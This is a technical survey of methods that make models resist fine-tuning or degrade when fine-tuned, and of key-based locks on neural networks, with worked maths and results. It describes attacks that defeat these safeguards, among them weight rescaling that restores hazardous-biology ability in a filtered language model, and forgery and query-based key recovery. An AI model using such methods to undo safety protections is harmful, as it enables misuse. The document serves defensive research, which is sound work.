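# Non-fine-tunable learning and self-degrading models

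## What it means for a model to resist fine-tuning

Non-fine-tunable learning trains a neural network to work normally on permitted tasks but perform poorly on a blocked one, even after someone trains it further on the blocked task. A self-degrading model instead loses its general abilities when someone trains it further for a blocked purpose, which leaves it of little use for anything. Both are responses to the way people now build AI systems. A developer spends heavily on one general model and often publishes it, and others then adapt it at a small fraction of the original cost, sometimes for purposes the developer would never have agreed to.

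The permitted domain is the data or task on which such a model must keep working. Papers also call it the source, original or authorized domain. The blocked domain is the data or task on which the model must fail, also called the target, restricted or unauthorized domain.

### Loss, gradients and the learning rate

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The smallest example has a single weight θ and always outputs θ. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses this toy model with the loss ½(θ − y)², where y is the right answer. If y is 1 and θ is 0, the loss is 0.5.

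The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes, here θ − y, or −1. A gradient step multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ goes from 0 to 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.405. With 0.5, θ moves halfway to y and the loss falls to 0.125. With 2.5, θ overshoots y, reaching 2.5, and the loss rises to 1.125.

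The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent uses the rule just given. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the gradient is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weight by 0.0001, while Adam's first step moves it by about 0.1. Some defences try to weaken the gradients an attacker would follow, so whether they work can depend on the attacker's choice of optimizer.

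Classifiers and language models output probabilities, and they are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22, and a random guess among ten classes gives 2.30. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they match. Between an even split over two answers and a model that gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. A defender can reduce this divergence on blocked data, which pushes the model's predictions towards an even split.

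Pre-training is the long first round of training, on a large and general dataset, starting from random weights. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights, usually on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. In the toy model, suppose pre-training has left θ at 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning takes 4 steps to bring the loss below 0.01, while training from 0 takes 19. Rosati and colleagues measure resistance this way, as the number of updates an attacker needs to reach a chosen loss. A defender who shifted the released weight to −1 would raise the count to 26, more than training from 0 takes. But an attacker who then raised the learning rate to 0.5 would need only 4 steps.

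### What a fine-tuner can choose

A fine-tuner chooses more than the learning rate. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for keeping a domain blocked even after fine-tuning, groups the other choices into how to initialise the model, which weights to update and how to run the optimization. In an image classifier, for example, the last layer turns internal features into one score per class. The fine-tuner can keep that layer or reset it to random values, and can then update every weight or only that layer's.

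These choices matter a great deal. Deng and colleagues took an undefended classifier, pre-trained on ten easy classes of photographs, and adapted it to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy was as follows.

| Starting weights | Weights updated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random (training from scratch) | All | 62.7% |
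| Pre-trained, last layer kept | All | 84.8% |
| Pre-trained, last layer reset | All | 85.1% |
| Pre-trained, last layer reset | Last layer only | 44.5% |

Resetting the last layer made almost no difference as long as the rest of the network could be updated. Updating only the last layer worked worse than training from scratch, so a defence that resists only last-layer tuning protects against only a weak attack.

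Language models can also be fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Each weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of width 16 holds about 131,000. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory use of full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the add-on's capacity. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

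An attacker with modest hardware can therefore use LoRA to do nearly as well as one who updates every weight. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so a defence that withstands one may not withstand the other.

### Three goals

Deng and colleagues set three goals for a protected model. Here f₀ is the original model, f is the protected one, φ is whatever fine-tuning the attacker applies, and L is the average loss.

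- Intactness: on permitted data, L(f) ≈ L(f₀). Protection costs the ordinary user little or nothing.
- Non-transferability: on blocked data, L(f) ≫ L(φ(f₀)). As released, the protected model does far worse than the original would after fine-tuning.
- Non-fine-tunability: on blocked data, L(φ(f)) ≫ L(φ(f₀)). The protected model still does far worse after the attacker has fine-tuned it too.

Non-transferability is the special case of non-fine-tunability in which the attacker does nothing. If φ on the left-hand side returns the model unchanged, the last condition becomes the one before it. Non-transferable learning, the older technique, aims only for intactness and non-transferability, and fine-tuning can undo its protection. Deng and colleagues found that a model protected this way scored 10.3% on the blocked images at release, no better than guessing, but 84.4% after 20 epochs of fine-tuning,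 within half a point of the undefended model.

A self-degrading model needs a different test, because the loss on blocked data may fall as the attacker hopes. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Few Steps Further* that an attack on a language model is useful only if the model then complies with harmful requests and is still capable. They therefore track harmful loss, the average prediction loss on harmful answers, and capability loss, the same quantity on general tasks. Self-degradation succeeds if capability loss rises while harmful loss falls.

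The three goals also don't require that a model remain adaptable. Intactness concerns the model as released, and a model could satisfy it while being impossible to adapt to anything. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) adds a condition called trainability, under which harmless fine-tuning should still work at about the usual speed. The paper treats this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning, but expects that without it ordinary users would press to have the defence undone. It also calls for generalization, meaning that the defence must hold against harmful examples the defender never saw.

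### Why training from scratch is the yardstick

"Far worse" needs a reference point, and the natural one is what the attacker could do without the protected model. An attacker with enough data and computing power can always train a model from scratch, so that is the worst outcome a defence can impose. If fine-tuning the protected model takes more resources than training from scratch, the attacker gains nothing from having it. Deng and colleagues count anything between training from scratch and fine-tuning the original model as a partial success for the attacker.

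*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) turned this into two measures. The first, for data, is the best performance an attacker can reach from the released model with n examples, minus the best that a randomly initialised model reaches with the same examples and search effort. An ideal defence brings this difference to zero or below. In the table above, the undefended model leads by about 22 points. The second, for computing power, is how much less computation the released model needs than the randomly initialised one to reach a given level of performance.

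The comparison depends on what the attacker could use instead of the protected model. On an easy task, a new model learns quickly, so pre-training gives little advantage to remove. Deng and colleagues saw high accuracy on handwritten digits with or without pre-training. The attacker may also have a better alternative than an untrained network. Henderson and colleagues point out, in discussing restricted access, that malicious users can switch if even one equally capable open model exists. The same applies to a protected model when a comparable unprotected one is available.

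By this yardstick, every defence has a limit, because an attacker with enough compute for pre-training can build an equivalent model, or use about as much compute to train a new one to imitate the protected model's outputs. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) concludes that no defence survives such an attacker, and assumes a budget far below that level. It measures the attacker's compute in GPU-hours, using the strategy that reaches the target with the least compute and including the failed trials needed to find good settings. A defence with a locking factor of 10 would turn a 20-hour adaptation into one of at least 200 hours.

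For a small image classifier, training from scratch is a realistic alternative, and a defence can make fine-tuning take at least as much work. This standard is much harder to meet for large language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered unwanted material out of the pre-training data and reports resistance to as much as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of adversarial fine-tuning, which the paper itself calls "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Thinking Machines puts the pre-training of today's leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, and 300 million is 0.003% of ten trillion. Research on language models therefore tends to accept a lower standard. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines strong resistance as the model never crossing a set threshold of harmfulness however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance as the model crossing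 it only after some minimum number of steps.

### Holding the weights, or only uploading data

The number of training steps a defence withstands depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, and the literature mixes two different cases. In the first, the attacker has the weights, because the developer published them or someone stole them. This attacker chooses the data, objective, optimizer, learning rate and length of training, and can alter the weights before training begins. The defender acts once, before release.

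Rosati and colleagues show how much that freedom matters. They took the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* and multiplied one set of weights in each attention unit by 8 while dividing a matching set by 8. The two changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same, but gradient steps now act on it differently. This rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no extra data. After 293 updates on questions about hazardous biology, the rescaled model got 69.3% of its training questions right, against 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for an unfiltered sister model. These are averages of three runs with a fair amount of spread. On questions kept out of training, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%.

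An adaptive attacker knows which defence the developer used and adjusts to it. Sakamoto and colleagues assume the attacker has this knowledge, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which a system must stay secure even when its design is public.

In the second case, the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload a dataset, the provider trains on it, and the customers use the resulting model through the provider's servers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe an attacker who controls only the uploaded data. The provider sets the learning rate and the number of steps, can filter the data, and can repair the model afterwards. Self-degradation is an awkward fit here because harmful examples can get into a dataset by accident, and an innocent customer could then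 pay for a ruined model.

A result from the service setting is therefore weak evidence about published weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list four kinds of access that attackers may have and argue that differences in such assumptions determine whether two methods can be compared. Some defences designed for providers have a stage that runs during the customer's fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues, who study released weights, consider only the parts of these defences that a developer can apply before release.

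### Protecting property and preventing misuse

People have wanted models like these for commercial and safety reasons. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats a well-trained model as intellectual property. Earlier protections required a secret key, but a user with the key could run the model on any data. Wang and colleagues proposed restricting the data as well, which they call applicability authorization. Henderson and colleagues are concerned with safety. They worry that a government could adapt a language model to identify dissidents, or that someone could adapt a drug-discovery system to develop chemical weapons. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of reason, arguing that others capture the value of the developer's investment and that harmful versions of the model damage the developer's reputation.

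The best defence depends on the owner's motive. An owner who wants to stop free-riding cannot list every task a competitor might choose, so the 2026 method, like the one from Apple, makes fine-tuning harder for all tasks. This also affects legitimate users, unless the owner gives them a secret that makes fine-tuning easier. A developer worried about misuse can usually name the domain and collect examples of it, and has good reason not to hinder fine-tuning in other domains.

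The cost of training from scratch is also a better benchmark for protecting the owner than for preventing misuse. If fine-tuning the model costs a competitor as much as training a new one, the competitor gains nothing by using it. But someone determined to build a weapon or a surveillance tool might pay that much anyway, and the harm would be the same.

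## Locking a model to a secret key, up to 2021

Owners of neural networks were trying to protect them as property before anyone trained a network to resist fine-tuning. Some methods let an owner prove, after a theft, that a suspect model is theirs. Others make a model work only for someone who holds a secret, so a stolen copy is worth little. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls these two approaches staining and locking, though most papers call the first watermarking.

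### Watermarks and forged watermarks

An owner can hide a watermark in a model's weights or in its behaviour. To mark the weights, the owner picks a secret matrix and a string of bits, then adds a term to the training loss so that multiplying the matrix by certain weights gives the string. To mark the behaviour, the owner trains the network to give odd, prearranged labels to a secret set of trigger images, and can later try those images on a suspect model through its public interface. Fingerprinting needs no extra training. The owner looks for unusual inputs that the finished model answers in a characteristic way, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same answers.

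*Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) calls such protection reactive, because the owner must first detect the theft and then take legal action. Thieves can also try to erase a watermark by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights or writing a new watermark over the old one.

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed that a thief can forge a watermark without erasing the real one. Suppose two of the marked weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the owner's secret row is (1, 1). The product is 0.3, which is positive and gives the bit 1. A thief who wants the bit 0 can keep the same weights and claim that the secret row is (−1, 1), which gives −0.7. Fan and colleagues forged a 256-bit watermark this way in 50 seconds, about 2.5% of the time it took to train the network, and without any training data. The standard check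 detected the forgery as reliably as the real watermark, even after they fine-tuned the network for another task. Forging trigger images took 100 seconds, and these also passed every time on the original task. After fine-tuning for the 100-class CIFAR-100 image set, the network still gave the prearranged labels to 25% of the real trigger images and 27.8% of the forged ones.

They found that the problem arises because a network's accuracy does not depend on its watermark, so a forger can change the watermark without reducing accuracy.

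### Passport layers

Fan and colleagues responded by making the model's accuracy depend on the secret, which turned the watermark into a lock. The secret, which they called a passport, consists of arrays of numbers. To make it, they fed 20 chosen images through a trained network and, for each protected layer, used the internal features of one image picked at random.

The lock replaces some of the normalization layers in an image classifier. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide over the input, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. A normalization layer then usually multiplies each channel by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. A passport layer does not store these numbers but computes them from the passport:

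γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ), β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

Here W is the layer's filters, P_γ and P_β are the passport, ∗ is the sliding operation, and Avg is the average of the result. The same filters also process the user's image, so training produces filters that work well with this passport and badly with others.

Another term in the training loss fixes the sign of each scale. For each channel it adds max(0.1 − γb, 0), where γ is the scale and b is the sign the owner wants, +1 or −1. A scale of 0.23 adds nothing to the loss if b is +1 and adds 0.33 if b is −1. Eight signs encode one text character, so a layer with 256 channels can hold a 32-character signature.

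With the right passport, the protected networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a small classifier called AlexNet scored 90.9%, against 91.1% without protection, and the larger ResNet-18 scored 94.6%, against 94.9%. With a random passport, accuracy fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, the level of random guessing for each dataset. With a partly wrong signature, AlexNet still scored about 82%.

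The passport locks the model only if every legitimate user receives it and supplies it whenever the model runs. A thief without it then gets the poor accuracy just described. Under this arrangement, running the model takes about 10% longer, and each user has to keep the passport safe. Fan and colleagues also proposed training the network to work both with and without the passport, and distributing it without one. This is more convenient, but anyone can use a stolen copy, and the passport serves only to prove ownership in a dispute.

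### Forging a passport

Fan and colleagues also tested their scheme against an attacker who has all the original training data, freezes the filters and retrains only the scales and shifts. On CIFAR-10, this attack reached at most 84% accuracy with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18. They attributed the resistance to the signs of the scales. To change sign, a scale must pass through zero, and near zero its channel produces almost no output, so the gradient that would push it across vanishes.

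*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that gets around this. The attacker has the weights but not the passport, and can see which layers lack their scales and shifts. The attacker gives those layers ordinary normalization, with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0. For each one, the attacker also adds a small two-layer network that takes all the layer's scales and adds a learned adjustment to each. Only the scales, the shifts and these small networks are trained. The adjustment lets a scale change sign without moving gradually through zero.

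The attack needs little data. In the table, the "direct" column shows the accuracy from retraining only the scales and shifts, and the next column adds the small networks.

| Protected model | Attacker's images | Right passport | Direct | With added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10% of training data) | 90.2% | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (2%) | 90.2% | 64.8% | 84.2% |
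| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 (10%) | 75.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 (2%) | 75.1% | 53.9% | 70.1% |

Even direct retraining recovers most of the locked model's accuracy when the attacker has a tenth of the data. The attack recovered less of the accuracy on harder data. With ten locked layers and Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, it reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the owner and 24.9% for direct retraining.

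To test an attacker who has none of the owner's images, Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10, training the protected ResNet-18 on 40,000 images and giving the attacker the other 10,000. The attack reached 92.2% accuracy, against 93.1% for the owner's model. About 92% of the recovered signs differed from the owner's, so the attacker could also claim the model with a different signature. In other tests the signatures were closer, with a quarter of the signs differing when only one layer was locked. How closely the signatures match matters in a dispute over ownership, but not to someone who just wants to use the model.

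Chen and colleagues suggested using a secret key to hide the positions of the passport layers, or tying the signature to the network's internal activations instead of its weights. Researchers tested later passport designs against further kinds of forgery. *Steganographic Passport* (2024) hides a user-identifying picture inside the passport. It reports that attackers failed the scheme's verification test when they tried to plant their own picture by altering a genuine passport or forging the key that reveals the picture. These attacks all involve faking a licence, but Chen and colleagues had shown that a thief did not need one.

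### Encrypting every parameter

A more direct lock encrypts the trained network's parameters. Wang and colleagues, who proposed non-transferable learning, give the 2020 scheme by Alam and colleagues as an example. It generates a series of keys from one master key and uses them to encrypt each weight through an S-box, a fixed substitution table used in ciphers. The owner does not have to retrain the network or change its structure.

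In a simplified version, suppose a weight is stored as the byte 80 and its key is 3. The owner combines the two with bitwise exclusive-or to get 83, uses the S-box of the AES cipher to replace 83 with 237, and publishes 237. A user with the right key reverses both steps and gets 80. A user whose key is 131, which differs from 3 in a single bit, gets 208. In the usual signed format that byte means −48, so a large positive weight has become negative.

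A user without the master key therefore has a full set of weights, but they bear no useful relation to the trained ones. A classifier with every weight scrambled should do no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy on ten classes. Alam and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning the encrypted weights did not restore the model.

The weak point of encryption is that a user with the key ends up with the plain weights in memory and can copy them, unless decryption happens inside protected hardware. Sutton and colleagues class encryption as an extrinsic method, meaning one that adds security from outside the network. They recommend their own lock partly because it stays in place when an attacker gets into the machine that runs the model.

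### Tying the network to a device

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, kept the key on a chip instead. The owner trains the network with the key, publishes the resulting weights and sells devices that contain the key. The scheme, called HPNN, adapts logic locking, a chip-design technique in which a circuit works properly only when it receives the right bits.

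Each protected neuron has one key bit K. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, a·x + b, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A protected neuron first multiplies the sum by (−1)^K, which flips its sign when K is 1 and leaves it unchanged when K is 0. When K is 1, a sum of 2 therefore gives an output of 0 instead of 2, and a sum of −2 gives 2 instead of 0. Someone who runs the published weights on an ordinary computer gets the wrong behaviour from every neuron whose bit is 1. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy then dropped by between 73.22% and 80.17%, depending on the network and dataset.

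Li, Zhao and colleagues also report a fine-tuning test in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. They found that an attacker who starts from a random wrong key uses more computation than training a new model takes. The lock would therefore count as a success if the standard is that breaking it must take more computation than training from scratch.

An attacker can recover the key without training anything. Flipping the sign of a neuron's sum has the same effect as reversing the signs of its weights and constant. The published file is therefore an ordinary network with some neurons reversed, and the key is a list of which ones. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed how a customer with one working device could reconstruct the list by sending the device inputs and reading its output scores.

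The attack goes through the network layer by layer. For each protected neuron, the attacker uses the published weights to find an input at which the neuron's sum is exactly zero. This works without knowing the neuron's own bit, because zero stays zero when its sign flips. The attacker then calculates a tiny change to the input that raises this sum without changing the other sums in the layer. If the device's output changes, the neuron has switched on and its bit is 0. If the output changes only when the attacker adjusts the input in the opposite direction, the bit is 1.

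For some neurons no such change exists, for example because an earlier layer is too narrow. The attacker then treats the missing bits as adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and trains them to match the device's outputs on random inputs. The attacker checks the resulting guesses against the next layer and, if they are wrong, flips the least certain bits until the check passes.

Li and colleagues recovered every key bit in all twelve of their tests without using any training data. The table gives the largest key they tried on each network. The "wrong keys" column shows the average accuracy over 16 random wrong keys.

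| Network and task | Key bits | Right key | Wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network, handwritten digits | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

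The wrong-key column shows another weakness of the lock. On the two larger networks, a thief could ignore the key and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues reported steep falls. The number of locked neurons probably explains much of the difference, since 196 is a small part of a large network. An owner could lock more neurons, but Li and colleagues argue that their attack also works on other variants, including ones that alter single weights or put the key bits in convolutional layers. They suggest building the key into the chip's arithmetic units, where each bit would affect more of the result, but leave that to future work.

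HPNN assumes the chip can store the key securely, but *RBNN* (2021) points out that many cheaper phones and devices lack secure storage. It instead derives the key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which relies on tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip's memory behave slightly differently. An attacker may still be able to recover such a key from the model's behavior. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure* (2025) broke a lock that used PUF bits to swap columns of weights in a binary network, whose weights take only two values. The attack recovered 85% of the key in a couple of minutes by tracking changes in accuracy, and the resulting model scored 93% on handwritten digits, compared with 96% for the original.

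*CoreLocker* (2024) removes a small part of the network and uses it as the key. People without the key get a weaker model, whose quality the owner can choose in advance. Sutton and colleagues add a component that disrupts the network unless a small patch appears in the corner of the input image. This requires no retraining, so they can give each customer a different lock. A 2026 method applies a related idea to fine-tuning, using a secret mask chosen during a large model's pre-training.

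### What a key cannot control

Even an unbreakable lock only controls who may use a model, so Wang and colleagues also wanted to restrict the data it can be used on. Their example is a company that trains a recommendation system on adults and does not want anyone to use it on teenagers. A key cannot enforce this, because the customer who would misuse the system already has authorized access. Ding and colleagues make the same criticism of encrypted networks.

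Keys also leak, and everyone who downloads the same HPNN model needs the same key, so a key recovered from one device unlocks every copy. Wang and colleagues wanted a restriction that would still work after a leak, and proposed training the network so that even a fully unlocked copy would do badly on data the owner had not authorized.

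## Non-transferable learning for image classifiers, 2021

Wang and colleagues released their non-transferable learning (NTL) method in June 2021 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The owner trains a network to do well on the permitted domain and badly on the blocked one, without any key.

A domain here is a set of images with its own look. The MNIST dataset contains neat handwritten digits, USPS contains digits that the US Postal Service scanned from envelopes, and SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View. All three have the same ten labels. A network trained on one such set usually keeps some of its accuracy on another. A classifier that Wang and colleagues trained only on MNIST recognised 86.4% of the USPS digits. When they trained it with USPS as the blocked domain, it recognised 14.5%, and its accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.9% to 97.9%.

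This version of NTL needs labelled images from both domains. Wang and colleagues also proposed a source-only version, in which the defender has no data from the blocked domain and trains against generated substitutes.

### Features that identify the domain

The theory behind NTL concerns the features that a classifier's feature extractor computes and passes to the last few layers. The theory starts from the information bottleneck, an account of what good features should keep and discard.

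The account relies on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. If the images are split evenly between two domains and the features always reveal an image's domain, the mutual information between features and domain is 1 bit, the maximum for two domains.

Write x for the image, y for its label and z for its features. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance n as anything that affects the image but carries no information about the label, such as the position of a digit in the frame. Wang and colleagues draw on their work for three properties of ideal features:

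- Sufficiency: I(z; y) = I(x; y). The features keep everything in the image that bears on the label.
- Minimality: I(z; x) is as small as sufficiency allows.
- Invariance: I(z; n) = 0. The features reveal nothing about the nuisance.

Wang and colleagues treat the domain as the nuisance, with n = 0 for a permitted image and n = 1 for a blocked one. Perfectly invariant features would look alike in both domains, so a last layer that worked on one would tend to work on the other. Ordinary training makes features partly invariant, which is why the MNIST classifier correctly classified most of the USPS digits. NTL keeps sufficiency on permitted images but reverses invariance, so training should raise I(z; n), the mutual information between the features and the domain.

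A short argument shows how the label and the domain compete for space in the features. The label and the domain shape the image, and the network computes the features from the image. Processing cannot add information, so the features cannot reveal more about the label and domain together than they do about the image: I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n). The right-hand side equals I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), where I(z; y | n) is what the features reveal about the label to someone who already knows the domain. Rearranging gives

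I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

Features that carry less information about the label can carry more about the domain. With ten equally common digits, a label carries 3.32 bits. Features that identify every digit in both domains have I(z; y | n) = 3.32 bits. Features that identify every permitted digit but carry no information about the blocked ones have 1.66 bits, the lowest value possible if every permitted digit is still to be identified.

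This argument shows only that the upper bound on I(z; n) rises. Wang and colleagues point out that I(z; n) itself could stay the same, so they also needed a way to increase it directly.

### Penalising the outputs

Ordinary training lowers L_S, the loss on permitted images. The simplest way to make the network bad at blocked images is to subtract their loss, L_A, from the total, so that training is rewarded for raising it. Wang and colleagues begin with

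L = L_S − min(β, α·L_A)

where α = 0.1 and β = 1. Both losses are KL divergences between the network's output and the true label, which amount to the cross-entropy loss when there is one right answer. The factor α sets how much errors on blocked images count, and β caps their contribution. (The June 2021 version prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes β as an upper bound.)

The cap matters because L_A has no upper limit. L_A is 13.8 when the network gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, and 20.7 at one in a billion. Suppose a network guesses at random among ten classes on permitted images, so that L_S is 2.3, and is so wrong on blocked images that L_A is 50. Without a cap, its total loss is 2.3 − 5 = −2.7. A useful network with L_S = 0.3 and L_A = 8 has a total of −0.5, so training would favor the useless network because its total is lower. With the cap,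 the useless network's total is 1.3 and the useful one's is still −0.5.

Wang and colleagues present a theorem that a higher loss on a domain means less mutual information between its features and its labels. The proof makes the strong assumption that the features relate to the true label only through the network's prediction. A network that called every 3 an 8 and every 8 a 3 would have a very high loss on those digits, but its features would still separate them perfectly.

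The paper acknowledges that training on the outputs alone might change only the last layers, while the extractor still produces similar features for both domains. Someone with a few labelled images from the blocked domain could then retrain the last layers and recover the model's accuracy on that domain.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To reach the extractor, Wang and colleagues multiply L_A by a measure of how far apart the two domains' features are:

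L = L_S − min(β, α·L_A·L_dis), where L_dis = min(β′, α′·MMD)

Here α′ is 0.1 and β′ is 1. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between a function's average on one sample and its average on the other, across a certain class of smooth functions. The discrepancy is large if some function in the class is high on most permitted features and low on most blocked ones. It is close to zero if the two samples overlap completely, because every function in the class then has about the same average on both.

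Nobody has to search for that function, because a formula based on pairs of samples gives the squared discrepancy. A kernel k scores how similar two samples are. NTL uses the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity of two permitted images to that of two blocked images, then subtracts twice the average similarity of a permitted and a blocked image:

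MMD = E[k(permitted, permitted′)] − 2·E[k(permitted, blocked)] + E[k(blocked, blocked′)]

Wang and colleagues use this squared quantity and call it MMD. Suppose all three averages are 0.9, a typical distance of about 0.3 between features. The result is 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.9 = 0, and the domains are indistinguishable. If training moves the domains apart until the average for mixed pairs falls to 0.1, a distance of about 1.5, the result is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.6. According to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), the discrepancy behaves as a true distance for kernels such as the Gaussian, so it can detect differences in spread or shape as well as in the average.

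A second theorem shows that, under simplifying assumptions such as features spread symmetrically around each domain's centre, raising MMD also raises I(z; n). To check the direction of this effect on MNIST, Wang and colleagues estimated I(z; n) by training small classifiers to tell from the features which domain an image came from. The estimate is 0 bits if a classifier can only guess and 1 bit if it is always right and certain. It rose during NTL training.

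### A worked example

If L_S = 0.3, L_A = 8 and L_dis = 0.9, the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 74% on permitted images and 0.03% on blocked ones. This L_dis is close to its maximum of 1. MMD can be at most 2 with one Gaussian kernel, but Wang and colleagues add together five kernels of different widths, which raises the limit on MMD to 10 and the limit on L_dis to 1.

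| | L_S | α·L_A·L_dis | After the cap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_A = 8 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.42 |
| L_A = 12 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 1 | −0.70 |

When L_A is 8, raising it to 9 lowers the total by 0.09, and raising L_dis to 1 instead lowers it by 0.08. The cap takes effect when L_A passes 11.1. At 12, making the blocked predictions worse or moving the features further apart no longer lowers the total, because the capped term is constant and its gradient is zero. Training can then lower the total only by improving on permitted images. For example, cutting L_S to 0.2 brings it to −0.80.

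Multiplying the two quantities also changes how much wrong answers lower the loss. With the outputs-only loss, an L_A of 8 lowers the total by 0.8 however similar the features are. With the product, the same errors lower it by only 0.08 if the features have barely separated and L_dis is 0.1. The product doesn't guarantee separation, though, because a network with L_dis at 0.1 could still reach the cap by raising L_A to 100.

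### Accuracy before and after

Wang and colleagues tested NTL on five sets of digits, on the photograph sets CIFAR10 and STL10, and on VisDA, which has 12 kinds of object. The digit sets were those described above plus MNIST-M, which puts MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and SYN-D, a set of synthetic digits. The researchers started from networks pre-trained on a large photograph collection, used 8,000 training images from each domain and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives accuracy for each permitted domain. The blocked columns show the average accuracy on the other four digit sets, which were blocked one at a time.

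| Permitted digits | Permitted, ordinary training | Permitted, NTL | Blocked, ordinary training | Blocked, NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 97.9% | 53.2% | 11.6% |
| USPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 45.1% | 9.0% |
| SVHN | 89.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST-M | 91.3% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 13.7% |
| SYN-D | 97.2% | 96.1% | 52.0% | 9.6% |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy. Many of the pairs transferred poorly even with ordinary training, which left little for a defence to remove. Ordinary training on USPS, for example, gives only 26.8% on SVHN. The most informative case is MNIST-M with MNIST blocked, because ordinary training transfers almost perfectly there, reaching 97.0% on MNIST. NTL reduced this to 11.7%.

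On the photographs, a network with STL10 as its permitted domain scored 85.4% there, compared with 87.0% for an ordinary classifier, and 9.4% on the blocked CIFAR10. On VisDA, with a VGG-19 network, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.8% on the permitted training set and from 45.2% to 8.9% on the blocked validation set. The results depended little on α. As α varied from 0.01 to 0.5, blocked accuracy stayed between 8.7% and 14.5% on three test pairs, although permitted accuracy on STL10 ranged from 82.9% to 88.0%.

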